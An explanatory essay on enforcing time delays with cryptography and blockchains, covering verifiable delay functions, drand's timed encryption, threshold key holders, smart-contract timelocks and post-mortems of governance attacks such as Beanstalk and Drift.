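Suppose the loading program at the shared computing facility requires a VDF proof for each new rule file, with the file's hash as the input. The operator could write the file and do the squarings in secret, then publish the file and install it the same day. Using a random challenge drawn before publication would allow the same thing. The users could prevent this by supplying the challenge themselves after they have read the notice.

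The proof shows only that the squarings were done. The operator could apply the new rules on one machine while another did the squarings, and an AI developer could likewise use a model it had promised to leave alone. To enforce a delay, something must withhold the file or model until the proof arrives. A proof handed over afterwards is evidence that time passed, but not that the file or model went unused.

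### From steps to seconds

If nobody can do more than ρ steps per second, a valid proof can't appear less than T/ρ seconds after the challenge is released. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova use this bound to identify answers that arrive sooner than a stated class of machine could produce them. In a waiting period, the bound gives the minimum wait, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover's clock. But ρ has to be estimated from the fastest hardware and software that anyone bound by the delay could obtain, because cryptography doesn't supply it.

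In September 2026 Yesmukhanov and Tlessova timed a Wesolowski VDF with 512-bit parameters on an Apple M4 computer. A million steps took about seven seconds, or 142,413 steps per second, and checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds. The checking time hardly changed between 631 steps and a million. By the same arithmetic, it would be feasible to check a proof for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever carry out. (A valid one would mean that someone had a trapdoor or had found a shortcut.)

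At that speed, a 30-day wait needs about 369 billion steps. A machine ten times faster would finish in three days. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) calls a factor of ten a reasonable estimate of an adversary's advantage, citing records for overclocked processors. That estimate looks low, since Peffers's FPGA was about 20 times faster than Fabrot's desktop. Even with a factor of ten, the Apple computer would take 300 days to produce a proof that guarantees a 30-day wait.

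A lottery can tolerate this, because a longer delay only postpones the draw. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues warn that a VDF would be a fragile way to prove how old a record is, since a tenfold speed-up lets a forger make it look ten times older. A waiting period has the same weakness if the party bound by it does the squaring and can buy better hardware.

### The ceremony for Ethereum's VDF

Whoever generates n knows its factors, p and q, and could keep them as a trapdoor. A one-time generation of public parameters that carries this risk is called a trusted setup. The trapdoor of a time-lock puzzle opens one message, but someone with the trapdoor to a VDF's n could skip every delay that anyone computes with it.

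One way to avoid the setup is to pick a random n too large for anyone to factor. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch call this impractical, partly because parallel hardware can speed up arithmetic on such long numbers too much. The usual alternative is a class group, an algebraic structure whose elements anyone can multiply but, it is thought, nobody can count. It needs no secret primes, but cryptographers have studied its security less, and some class groups are known to be weak.

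The developers of Ethereum, a large blockchain, chose a trusted setup. Ethereum picks the computers that propose its next blocks by combining random values from current proposers, and the last one to contribute can bias the result slightly. A VDF would keep the result hidden until it was too late for that proposer to choose a value based on it. To generate n, the developers planned a ceremony with about 1,000 participants, using a protocol that Chen, Hazay and colleagues present in *Diogenes*. Each participant would contribute secret shares of p and q, and together they would compute n without anyone learning either prime. CoinDesk reported that the participants, up to 1,024 of them, would all have to collude to recover the secret, so one honest participant would be enough to protect it.

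The Ethereum Foundation and its partners commissioned an audit from the cryptography company Zengo. *The Red Wedding* (David, Drake and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack the audit uncovered, which exploited two measures meant to save time and space. Because p and q must both be prime, the participants generate many candidates and discard most of them. Instead of proving that they had handled every candidate honestly, they would reveal the random numbers used for the discarded ones. The protocol also packed each participant's values for many candidates into one encrypted message. The packed values shared some of their randomness, so the revealed numbers provided equations for decrypting the remaining candidates. If fewer than half of the candidates remained, anyone who read the transcript could work out p and q.

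A single reader who hadn't taken part could thus break the delay, which was supposed to require 1,024 participants to collude. The designers revised the protocol, and Zengo found no open security issues in the latest version of the paper. But Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, give the attack as the reason for abandoning the RSA approach.

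### MinRoot and the parallel speed-up

The Ethereum Foundation moved to MinRoot, a VDF with no secret primes. Each round takes a fifth root modulo a known 256-bit prime p. Computing the root the usual way takes about 254 squarings in a row, while checking it takes only a few multiplications. MinRoot's designers claimed that nobody, even with 2¹²⁸ processors, could run it more than twice as fast as the reference version. The company Supranational had already built a MinRoot chip that ran each round in 230 nanoseconds.

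In April 2023 the Foundation invited outside cryptographers to spend three days attacking the design. Leurent, Mennink and colleagues (2023) report in *Analysis of MinRoot* that they found a way to compute the roots in parallel. The root of a product is the product of the roots, so an attacker can store the fifth roots of many small primes in advance. Adding multiples of p to a number doesn't change it modulo p, so the attacker tests millions of these sums at once to find one that factors into small primes. Modulo 23, for example, 13 is the same as 36 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. The fifth roots of 2 and 3 are 6 and 18, so the fifth root of 13 is 6 × 6 × 18 × 18, which is 3 modulo 23.

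Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues estimate in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024) that 2²⁹ processors (about 540 million) would give a 20-fold speed-up for MinRoot's prime. That speed-up breaks the security claim by a wide margin, but the estimate ignores the time processors need to communicate. A round lasts 230 nanoseconds, in which light travels only 70 metres, so the processors would all have to fit inside a sphere about 35 metres across to get an answer back within one round. At the one watt per core they assume, the processors would draw about 540 megawatts, and nobody has shown that such a machine would work.

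Even so, the attack refuted an assumption behind MinRoot and two earlier designs, Sloth++ and VeeDo. A larger prime might defeat this attack, but Herold and colleagues concluded that cryptographers don't yet know what attacks to look for. Cryptographers had judged MinRoot by methods developed for hash functions and ciphers, which reveal little about delay. The Foundation stopped recommending VDFs for use within Ethereum.

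Repeated squaring with a 2,048-bit n is better protected against this trick, because numbers of that length almost never split into small primes. Parallelism can still speed it up slightly, though. Leurent and colleagues also describe a way to do five squarings of 256-bit numbers in the time of four, using about 2,000 processors, and the method doesn't require a prime modulus. The gain depends heavily on assumptions about the hardware, but a careful estimate of ρ should allow for it.

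### Delay proofs from hash functions

Since chains of hashes need no trapdoor, they would be an attractive basis for VDFs. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that no VDF exists in the random-oracle model, where the hash function is a random lookup table. The slides by Guan and colleagues sketch the main idea. If checking a result takes s lookups, a general theorem provides a way to compute the result in about s² lookups. Checking has to be quick, so s² is far smaller than T and the delay disappears. (The full proof is harder because soundness only has to hold against attackers with limited computing power.)

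The result rules out VDFs that treat the hash function as a black box, but it leaves open combining a hash chain with a general-purpose proof system that works through the function's actual circuit. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch consider such designs plausible candidates for resisting quantum computers, which would break both Wesolowski's and Pietrzak's VDFs. But Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues estimate that, with the general-purpose systems of 2019, making a proof takes more than 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

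Abusalah, Azari and colleagues (2025), in *On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles*, take another route and turn any time-lock puzzle into a VDF. Their construction also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which is not yet practical. The resulting VDF is "one-time", meaning the delay holds only against attackers who haven't studied the public parameters beforehand. That would be a serious restriction if the same parameters were meant to be used for many waits.

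A waiting period may not need a VDF. Lotteries need a unique result, but someone who only wants evidence that time has passed can accept any of several valid proofs. Hash functions are enough to build such proofs, which are called proofs of sequential work. Pietrzak notes that they need no setup ceremony. They also have no n for a quantum computer to factor, but they still need a fresh challenge and an estimate of ρ.

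## Secrets released by a group of key holders

Puzzles and VDFs measure time by computation, so the length of a wait depends on the hardware that runs them. People or servers using an ordinary clock can release a key on the right day, but everyone has to trust them not to release it sooner.

### May's escrow agents

*Timed-Release Crypto* (May, 1993), posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy, described such a scheme. One purpose was to let cryonics customers, who hope to be revived after decades frozen, send money to their future selves beyond the reach of tax collectors.

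In May's scheme, anyone may copy the encrypted message. The sender splits the key into, say, eight pieces, any five of which can rebuild it, and pays escrow agents to hold them for a period such as 30 years. The agents could also wait for an event, such as a landing on Mars or the sender's death. They don't know what they are holding, and rating services make some deposits to test whether agents open them early. Agents can't tell these tests from real deposits, so they take a risk if they open any deposit early.

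May (1995) later called the proposal "more conceptual than practical". The agents would have to look after every customer's deposit for decades, and the work would grow with each new customer.

### Agents who publish on a schedule

The second half of the 1996 paper by Rivest and colleagues relieves the agents of storage. Each agent prepares a series of secrets, one for every hour, and publishes each secret when its hour comes. A sender uses them as follows:

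1. Encrypt the message with a random key K and publish the result.
2. Split K into shares with Shamir's method, so that any k of them are enough.
3. Send each share to a different agent, who encrypts it under the secret for the release hour and sends it back.
4. Publish the encrypted shares.

At the release hour the agents publish their secrets, as they would have done anyway, and anyone can decrypt the shares and rebuild K.

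An agent can create the series backwards by choosing the last secret at random and hashing it to get the one before, and so on. Anyone who has one secret can then compute all the earlier ones, but none of the later ones.

A dishonest agent could still keep a copy of a share while encrypting it. In an offline version, the agents never see the shares. Each agent starts by publishing a public key for every future date, then publishes each matching private key when its date arrives. Rivest and colleagues calculated that daily keys for 50 years would take up about 3.6 megabytes per agent. In *Trust through anonymity; time vaults*, Ping (1998) proposed much the same design and asked for volunteers to run servers with weekly keys for a three-month trial.

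If a new key were needed every three seconds instead of every day, the list for 50 years would grow to about 105 gigabytes. The system now in use releases a new key every three seconds but needs only one public key.

### Encrypting to a round number

The League of Entropy is a group of companies, universities and foundations that jointly publish random numbers. Their servers run a program called drand. In each round, the servers together sign the round number, and lotteries and blockchains use the signature as their source of randomness. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) showed that the same signature can serve as a decryption key.

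The method uses points on elliptic curves, which can be added like numbers. If G is a point, sG means G added to itself s times. Computing sG is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from G and sG. The League's public key is P = sG, where s is its secret key. A hash function turns the round number ρ into a point H(ρ), and the signature for that round is π = sH(ρ).

The method also needs a pairing, a function e that combines two points so that e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab). Encryption and decryption then take four steps:

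1. The sender picks a random number r and computes U = rG and a mask, e(P, H(ρ))^r.
2. The sender hides the key to the file with the mask, and publishes U, the hidden key and the encrypted file.
3. When round ρ arrives, the League publishes π, as it does in every round.
4. The recipient computes e(U, π), which equals the mask, and uses it to uncover the key.

The sender and the recipient both arrive at e(G, H(ρ))^(rs), the sender from r and P, the recipient from U and π. Until round ρ, outsiders have neither r nor π. (In the full scheme, the sender derives r by hashing the hidden key with a random number, so that the recipient can recompute r and detect tampering.)

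A toy version replaces points with numbers modulo 101 and the pairing with multiplication, so raising to the power r becomes multiplying by r. If G = 3 and s = 7, then P = 21. In this example, the round number hashes to 10. With r = 4, the sender publishes U = 12 and uses the mask 4 × 21 × 10 = 840, which is 32 modulo 101. The League later publishes π = 7 × 10 = 70, and the recipient computes 12 × 70 = 840, which gives the same mask. The toy version isn't secure, because anyone can divide P by G to find s.

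No member of the League knows s. Each member i receives a share sᵢ of it in a joint ceremony, but nobody ever puts the shares together. For each round, member i computes sᵢH(ρ), and any k of these partial results combine into sH(ρ).

The League's original network could not support this because each round's signature also covered the previous signature, so nobody knew in advance what a later round would sign. The networks it has launched for timed encryption sign only the round number. The current one, quicknet, has run since 23 August 2023 with a round every three seconds, according to drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability* (2023).

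Each round number therefore corresponds to a specific time. The prize-draw site *Random winners anyone can check* used round 34,468,412 for a draw at 10:50 UTC in early December 2026. Thirty days contain 864,000 rounds, so locking a file for 30 days from that draw would mean encrypting it to round 35,332,412.

### What the recipient gains over a puzzle

Unlike a puzzle, a tlock message opens within seconds of the chosen time, and nobody has to keep a computer running during the wait. Gailly and colleagues measured about 1,000 key decryptions per second on a desktop processor.

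If users of the shared computing facility lock their auction bids to the same round, one signature opens them all. If each bid were locked in its own puzzle instead, someone would have to run a long computation for every bidder who refused to open theirs. With either method, nobody can tell before the deadline whether a locked file contains a real bid or junk.

A round's signature is also evidence that the round has arrived. A third-party library for blockchain programs, future-drand, uses signatures this way to detect clocks that run slow. The facility's loading program could also reject a new rule file until it received the signature for a round 30 days after the notice. The operator could then no longer shorten the wait by setting a clock forward, but could still replace the loading program.

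### Who keeps the time

Protocol Labs, Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security and the University of Chile founded the League in 2019, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*. By early 2023 the League had 23 servers, or nodes, any 13 of which could sign together. Two universities joined in 2025: Switzerland's Lucerne in March, according to drand, and Spain's Polytechnic University of Catalonia in July, according to the company Randamu's *Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya Joins League of Entropy* (2025). The Threshold Association, a Swiss non-profit that Randamu launched in May 2025, now oversees the League (Randamu, 2025).

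drand's *Join us as a partner!* puts the membership at 15 independent organisations but doesn't state the threshold. The League has usually set it just above half the nodes, which would make it eight if each organisation ran one node.

The number of organisations matters more here than the number of nodes, because one organisation can run several nodes. In 2023 slides, Gailly and colleagues counted 21 nodes but only 18 organisations. The threshold was 11 nodes, so as few as eight organisations could have reached it.

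The main network has a good record. In February 2024, *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) put its uptime at 100%, and drand's status page shows no downtime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026. The post-mortem covered a failure on the League's test network, where software bugs had stopped three of the four chains of rounds for about 45 minutes. In December 2024, a relay server sometimes returned an old round to users who asked for the latest one (drand, *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses*, 2024). Users could still fetch a round by its number, as someone opening a tlock message would.

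When a message must stay locked for a long time, a deliberate shutdown of the network is a bigger concern than an outage. The first network to support timed encryption, fastnet, opened in March 2023. Within months, an outside programmer found that its signatures departed from a technical standard. This didn't make them insecure, but the League voted to replace fastnet with quicknet and to close fastnet after a transition. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* explains that the League couldn't warn users directly because it doesn't know who they are. Once a network closes, nobody publishes the keys for later rounds. A message locked to one of those rounds stays locked unless enough former members have kept their shares and agree to sign.

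Someone also has to pay for the network. In 2026 Filecoin, a storage blockchain that needs drand's random numbers to produce its blocks, granted $120,000 for drand's operation and maintenance, and a later round of Filecoin grants added $31,000. This dependence gives Filecoin a reason to keep paying, but someone who locks a message for 30 years is assuming that Filecoin or another sponsor will still have a reason to pay.

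### Choosing the threshold

With the League's threshold of 13 out of 23, 13 dishonest members can open a message early, and n − k + 1 = 11 absent members can block it. If the League had required 20 signatures, early opening would have taken 20 dishonest members, but four absent members could have stopped the rounds.

Suppose that each member independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest and a 10% chance of being absent at the release time. The binomial distribution then gives these risks:

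| Threshold | Chance that members can open early | Chance that the release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 5 of 8 (May's example) | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 200 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 5 |
| 13 of 23 (the League in 2023) | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 230,000 |

In a group of eight, raising the threshold reduces one risk but increases the other. Adding members can reduce both risks if the new members are as reliable as the existing ones.

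Opening early is the worse of the two failures because nobody can undo it. When members are absent, they can come back and sign the missed round, so the message still opens, but late. A sender who cares more about secrecy than punctuality should therefore prefer a high threshold, as long as members are unlikely to lose their shares for good.

The table understates the risk of failure because members don't fail independently. Gailly and colleagues report that the League lets no cloud provider host more than 30% of its nodes. With 23 nodes, each provider can host at most six, so one provider's outage can't stop the rounds. But all the nodes run drand, and the bugs on the test network hit many nodes at once.

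### Collusion without a trace

Suppose that 13 of the 23 members want to read a message locked until 2030. Each privately computes a partial signature for that round, and they combine these to decrypt the message. The other ten members see nothing unusual, even when the League publishes the signature in 2030, because sH(ρ) is the same whichever members compute it. If the 13 pool their shares instead, they learn s and can decrypt messages locked to any future round.

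Even if the early signature leaked, it would show only that enough members had cheated or had their shares stolen, not which ones. With tlock, the people who can open a message early may be strangers to the sender, whereas a puzzle's setter already knows the message.

May's test deposits could catch some key holders who collude to unlock secrets early. A tester could lock the key to a small cryptocurrency account until a future round and watch whether the money moved before then. But colluders who suspected a trap could leave the money alone.

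Ping suggested that some servers should be anonymous, since operators who don't know each other can't easily conspire. An attacker could set up many anonymous servers, so Ping advised mixing anonymous servers with well-known ones. The League publishes its members' names, which helps users judge whether the members would conspire, but also lets an attacker identify whom to bribe or hack.

A long wait gives attackers more time to steal shares one by one. In a message that May (1995) quotes, Amir Herzberg recommended refreshing the shares periodically, so that a share stolen one year can't be combined with one stolen the next. The League does this in resharing ceremonies, which also let it admit new members without changing the public key. But the secret key doesn't change either, so 13 people who kept their shares from the same old ceremony could still reconstruct it, even if they had all left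 the League. The sender has to trust past members to have erased their shares.

These precautions are useless if someone can compute s from the public key. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer could do so, and in December 2026 concerns arose that ordinary computers might too. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that the Foundation considered a system used by privacy apps vulnerable to today's computers. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, identified the system as BN254, an elliptic curve also used by evmnet, another of drand's networks.

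Quicknet uses a stronger curve, BLS12-381, but Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reported that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had extended the warning to that curve. In Halvorsen's summary, Buterin considers Ethereum's validator cryptography "no longer comfortably safe". Anyone who broke quicknet's public key could open every message locked to it without any member's help. The League could move to another curve, but that wouldn't protect messages that others had already copied.

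### Witness encryption

Witness encryption would remove the need for a group of key holders. The sender encrypts a message to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the message. Liu, Jager, Kakvi and Warinschi proposed in 2018 to use Bitcoin as the clock. The computers that maintain Bitcoin's blockchain add a block about every ten minutes, and each block takes an enormous number of guesses to produce. The statement could be that 4,320 valid blocks follow today's latest one, which would mean a wait of about 30 days.

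The recipient would only have to download the blocks once they existed. An attacker who wanted to open the message early would have to produce 4,320 blocks faster than all of Bitcoin's miners combined. The statement must also specify how hard each block must be to produce, or the attacker could make easy ones. No committee could open the message early or refuse to release it, but the wait would still depend on miners continuing to work.

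Nobody can use this scheme yet because it needs multilinear maps, a generalisation of pairings that, according to Gailly and colleagues, cryptographers have not managed to construct securely. Indistinguishability obfuscation is another way to build witness encryption, but it is as impractical here as it is for puzzles and VDFs.

In *Time-Based Cryptography From Weaker Assumptions*, Abram, Roy and Simkin show that a sufficiently efficient form of witness encryption would also make delay encryption possible. Senders could lock any number of messages to one name, much as tlock users lock them to one round, and a single long computation would open them all. Abram and colleagues don't know how to build a witness encryption scheme that efficient. The only known version of delay encryption avoids witness encryption but depends on a new and little-studied assumption about isogenies, which are maps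 between elliptic curves.

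## Delays enforced by a blockchain

A blockchain can stop an operator from putting its own new rules into effect, if those rules run on the blockchain. Puzzles, proofs and key holders can't do this, though they can keep people from reading something. Many programs on Ethereum and similar ledgers hold other people's money, and some make the people in charge wait before changing anything. Thieves have a strong interest in getting around these waits, so there is plenty of evidence about how the waits fail.

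### How a shared ledger keeps time

Thousands of computers hold copies of a blockchain and reject any new block that breaks its rules. Each block has a number and a timestamp, so all the computers can apply a rule such as "not before 1 January 2030" in the same way. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a delay can also be set as a number of blocks. A Bitcoin miner can write a slightly wrong time into a block, so Bitcoin's time locks use the median timestamp of the last 11 blocks, which one miner can hardly change.

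Ending a wait early would require persuading most of the network to adopt different rules. Ethereum's users made such a rule change in 2016. In June a thief took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO, but the fund's code prevented the thief from withdrawing it for several weeks. That gave users time to agree on an exception to the ledger's rules, and in July they moved the money to a contract that paid the investors back. A minority rejected the change and still runs the unaltered ledger under the name Ethereum Classic.

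### Bitcoin's absolute and relative locks

Bitcoin records money as outputs, which are amounts that each carry a condition for spending them, usually a signature. At first, users could put a date only on a transaction, and the network would ignore the transaction until that date. Spark's *Bitcoin Timelocks* explains that this delay is weak because whoever holds the private key can write a second transaction without the date.

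Todd (2014), in *BIP 65*, proposed putting the earliest spending date into a transaction output. If an output requires Alice's signature and is locked until a date in 2030, the network rejects any earlier attempt to spend it, even by Alice. Bitcoin has enforced such locks since December 2015.

*BIP 112* (2015) added relative locks, which count from the moment the output enters the ledger. They suit an escrow whose starting date nobody knows in advance. For example, any two of Alice, Bob and an agent can spend the money at any time, but after 30 days Alice can take it back alone. Under *BIP 68*, a relative lock is a whole number of blocks or of 512-second units, up to 65,535. Thirty days rounds up to 5,063 units, and the longest lock counted in these units is about 388 days.

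Nobody can cancel or extend these locks. That is fine for savings, but a waiting period for rule changes is of little use if nobody can stop a bad change.

### A timelock contract step by step

Programs on Ethereum, called contracts, can enforce more complex conditions. For governance, projects often use TimelockController, from the free code library of the security company OpenZeppelin. A project places it between the people who decide on changes and the contract that holds the money, so that the contract accepts administrative commands only from the timelock.

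OpenZeppelin's *How to manage roles of a TimelockController* and its related guides describe four roles:

- Proposers queue actions. The only proposer should normally be a voting contract, which queues whatever the voters approve.
- Cancellers can remove an action from the queue. Proposers get this power automatically.
- Executors carry out actions whose wait is over. A project can open this role to everyone, so that nobody can block an approved change by failing to carry it out.
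- Administrators appoint and dismiss the others. The timelock itself holds this role, so a change of personnel has to wait like any other action.

An action goes through four steps:

1. A proposer submits the exact instructions, along with a delay no shorter than the contract's minimum.
2. The timelock computes a hash of the instructions and stores it with the earliest time for execution. Anyone can read the instructions in the ledger.
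3. Until someone executes the action, a canceller can delete the entry.
4. Once the time has passed, an executor submits the instructions again. The timelock hashes them and runs them only if the result matches an entry that is ready.

The stored hash commits proposers to a specific action, so they can't show the public one change and execute another. Two identical actions would have the same hash, so proposers can add an arbitrary number to tell them apart. OpenZeppelin lists only four states for an action: unset, waiting, ready and done. There is no expired state, so an action that nobody executes or cancels stays ready indefinitely, and an executor could run it a year later, after people have stopped watching for it.

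The minimum delay also needs protection. If proposers could change it immediately, they could set it to zero and execute whatever they liked without notice. OpenZeppelin therefore requires them to queue any change to the minimum and wait out the current minimum before it takes effect. If that minimum is 30 days, proposers can still remove the delay, but everyone has 30 days' notice.

When a project sets up the contract, it can appoint an account as a second administrator, whose appointments and dismissals take effect immediately. OpenZeppelin advises giving up this role promptly. Otherwise, whoever controls the account can dismiss every canceller and appoint a proposer of their own. Their actions would still have to wait 30 days, but nobody could cancel them.

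In OpenZeppelin's version, cancellers can also abuse their position by cancelling their own dismissal. Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock*, written for a lending business, prevents this by not letting cancellers cancel role changes.

The hash fixes the instructions, but the instructions may only be to run the program at a particular address. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) covers a case from May 2023 in which an attacker exploited this at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money comes from. Voters approved a proposal that looked like an earlier, harmless one. The attacker then replaced the program at its address with another, which gave the attacker more votes than everyone else combined. The approved instructions hadn't changed, so a reviewer also has to check that whatever they point to can't change during the wait.

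### How long protocols wait

Many projects let the holders of a token vote on changes, an arrangement called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, after the 2016 fund. The waits between approval and effect vary widely:

| Project | Wait for an approved change |
|---|---|
| Compound (lending) | 2 days |
| Uniswap (exchange) | 2 days |
| Aave (lending) | 1 day, or 7 for the most sensitive changes |
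| Aztec (private transactions) | 30 days |
| Drift (exchange), until April 2026 | None for its council |

People who follow the votes get more notice than this. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* recorded in March 2024 that an Aave proposal waited 7,200 blocks, or one day, before voting began, and that voting then lasted ten days.

A two-day delay is short compared with how long people take to respond. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports that Compound's voters took a median of 1.34 days to vote after voting opened, and that votes against a proposal took longer, 1.58 days on average. Someone who needed that long to decide that a queued change was dangerous would have about ten hours left to stop it or withdraw. Voters have no reason to act before the vote closes, though, so people might respond faster in an emergency.

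### Exit windows and how L2BEAT rates them

Ethereum handles only a few dozen transactions per second, so much of its traffic has moved to rollups, separate systems that process transactions in bulk and post the results to Ethereum. Users deposit their money in a contract on Ethereum, and whoever can upgrade that contract can take the money. The research group L2BEAT rates how well each rollup protects its users from such theft.

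L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines the exit window as the delay before an upgrade minus the time a withdrawal takes. If upgrades wait 30 days and a withdrawal takes seven, users have 23 days to notice the upgrade and decide whether to leave. L2BEAT counts the window as zero if the rollup's operators can block withdrawals by stopping work or by ignoring a user's requests. It marks a window of 30 days or more green, 7 to 30 days yellow, and anything shorter red. It adds a warning if a security council, a small group with emergency powers, can upgrade the contract instantly.

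L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* combines these windows with limits on the council:

| | Time to exit before ordinary upgrades | Security council |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | No minimum | No requirements |
| Stage 1 | 7 days | At least 8 members, of whom 75% must agree; can upgrade at once |
| Stage 2 | 30 days | Can act at once only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect |

If a council of eight needs six votes to act, six members can change everything without notice, and any three can block an emergency repair. L2BEAT counts all keys held by one organisation as one member, and asks for members from different companies and countries.

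Part of the time it takes to leave a rollup is an enforced delay. Many rollups, known as optimistic rollups, accept posted results as correct unless someone proves an error within a challenge period, which has usually been seven days. Withdrawals have to wait for that period to end. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum for Stage 1 to five days, allowing one day to overcome attackers who pay to keep challenges off the ledger and four for network delays of unknown cause. Stage 2 still requires seven. Base, a rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, has made the same cut, and its *Faster Withdrawals* reports a one-day wait for withdrawals backed by two different kinds of proof. If the upgrade delay stays the same, faster withdrawals give users more time to decide whether to leave.

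A long upgrade delay doesn't guarantee a long exit window. Aztec's governance has to wait 30 days before making an upgrade, but users still get only short exit windows because governance can alter parts of the rollup contract, according to *Transfer Rollup Ownership to a Gating Contract*, a proposal from Aztec's developers' forum. The proposal would prevent anyone from changing users' right to withdraw. Governance could then wait less than 30 days, because users would no longer need to leave before a change took effect.

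*Beyond Stage 2*, a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, argues that even a 30-day exit window protects users poorly. If everyone left a large rollup, they would pay nearly a billion dollars in fees, while an attacker could start a hostile upgrade for the price of one small transaction. The attacker could then demand a payment slightly smaller than those fees. Much of the money is also held in other contracts, which may not release it within 30 days. An exit window works best when few users need it, because the threat of losing users restrains whoever controls the upgrades.

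### How many systems can still change at once

Most rollups have no exit window. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) analysed L2BEAT's data on 129 scaling projects as of July 2025. In 111 projects (86%), whoever controlled upgrades could carry them out instantly. In 65 projects, withdrawals would freeze if a short list of approved operators stopped work. The 86% refers to regular upgrades, so some of the other 18 projects may also have had a council with instant emergency powers. It also counts every project equally, regardless of how much money each one holds.

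L2BEAT tightened its definitions in June 2025. According to the crypto news site Bankless, 26 of the 136 projects L2BEAT then listed still qualified as "layer 2" systems, the category that includes rollups, and eight had reached Stage 1.

So far, users have suffered more from outages than from hostile upgrades. In 19 of the 32 incidents from June 2022 to August 2025 that Ishmaev and colleagues collected, the machine that orders transactions had stopped or slowed. They still treat instant upgrades as a high-priority risk, because a single hostile one could take all the funds before anyone could withdraw.

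Developers keep the power to upgrade immediately mainly to fix bugs. L2BEAT points out that a team can easily launch a Stage 2 rollup that is very unsafe, since the stages measure who has control, not whether the code works. Removing the power makes sense once the people who hold it are a bigger risk than the bugs they might need to fix.

### Beanstalk: a wait before the vote

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital dollar, normally gave its members a week to vote on a change. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after one day and put it into effect immediately.

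On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send themselves Beanstalk's funds. A day later they borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The attacker used the money to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, and the attacker kept about $80 million of it.

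The attacker waited the one day that the emergency procedure required, but that day came before the vote was decided, when the proposal had almost no support and members had little reason to worry. A one-day delay after the vote would have let members see that the proposal had passed, and it would have prevented the attacker from buying the votes with a loan that lasted seconds. Many voting contracts now count only the votes that people held when voting opened, which also prevents anyone from using votes borrowed after that point.

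### Drift: a council with no wait

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a security council of five. Any two members could give any administrative order, and it took effect at once. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain security company, reconstructs the attack:

- On 11 March 2026 the attacker began to create a worthless token, then traded it back and forth to give it a price history of around $1.
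- By 23 March they had tricked two council members into signing transactions whose contents the members misunderstood. A Solana signature normally expires within about a minute, but these transactions used a feature that keeps signatures valid indefinitely.
- On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which happened to void the signatures.
- By 30 March the attacker had two valid signatures again.
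- At 16:05 UTC on 1 April they submitted the signed transactions and took control of the exchange. They made it accept the worthless token as security for loans, raised the withdrawal limits, and emptied it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

BlockSec puts the loss at $285 million, while Drift puts it at $295 million. Investigators at TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that moving to a council without a timelock removed Drift's "last line of defense".

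A very short timelock would probably not have helped. The research firm Four Pillars reports that Drift warned its users at about 18:10, two hours after the attack began, and Drift says it paused the exchange at 18:31. The pause took nearly two and a half hours even though the withdrawals were visible, and a queued change of administrator attracts far less attention. Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for such changes. That delay would also have given the two signers, and the three members who had signed nothing, a chance to read what the council had approved.

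Drift has since made timelocks a condition of reopening, with automatic alerts when someone queues a sensitive action. Wormhole, a service that moves funds between blockchains, also delayed two transfers of the stolen money, of about 59 bitcoin and 558 ether, until late July.

Other projects have suffered similar attacks. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a disguised change to the program that controlled its wallet. That change also took effect at once. Ten days before the attack on Drift, thieves exploited another project, Resolv. According to Four Pillars, a single key could create new tokens there.

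A council's membership needs as much protection as its orders. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, held a preliminary vote in 2026 on letting council members replace their own keys. L2BEAT (2026) reports that under the approved plan, a new key takes effect only after 18 days, which gives the real member time to notice if a thief tries to take over the seat. By comparison, Drift's attacker needed three days to obtain signatures from a new council.

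### How often someone notices in time

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that a timelock delays an unsafe action but doesn't prevent it unless someone notices the action and has the power to cancel it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined the 48 DAOs with the largest treasuries and found that, because of basic design flaws, many still have the weaknesses that recent attacks exploited.

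Nobody seems to have counted how often people cancel a queued action because they spotted a problem. The closest measurement is from *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared the descriptions of more than 10,000 executed proposals with what their code did. It found 69 malicious proposals that nobody had reported, involving more than 500 ether, and another 475 that were careless rather than malicious. Those 69 are less than 1% of the sample, but the sample excludes every proposal that someone caught and cancelled, so it can't show what share of attacks gets through.

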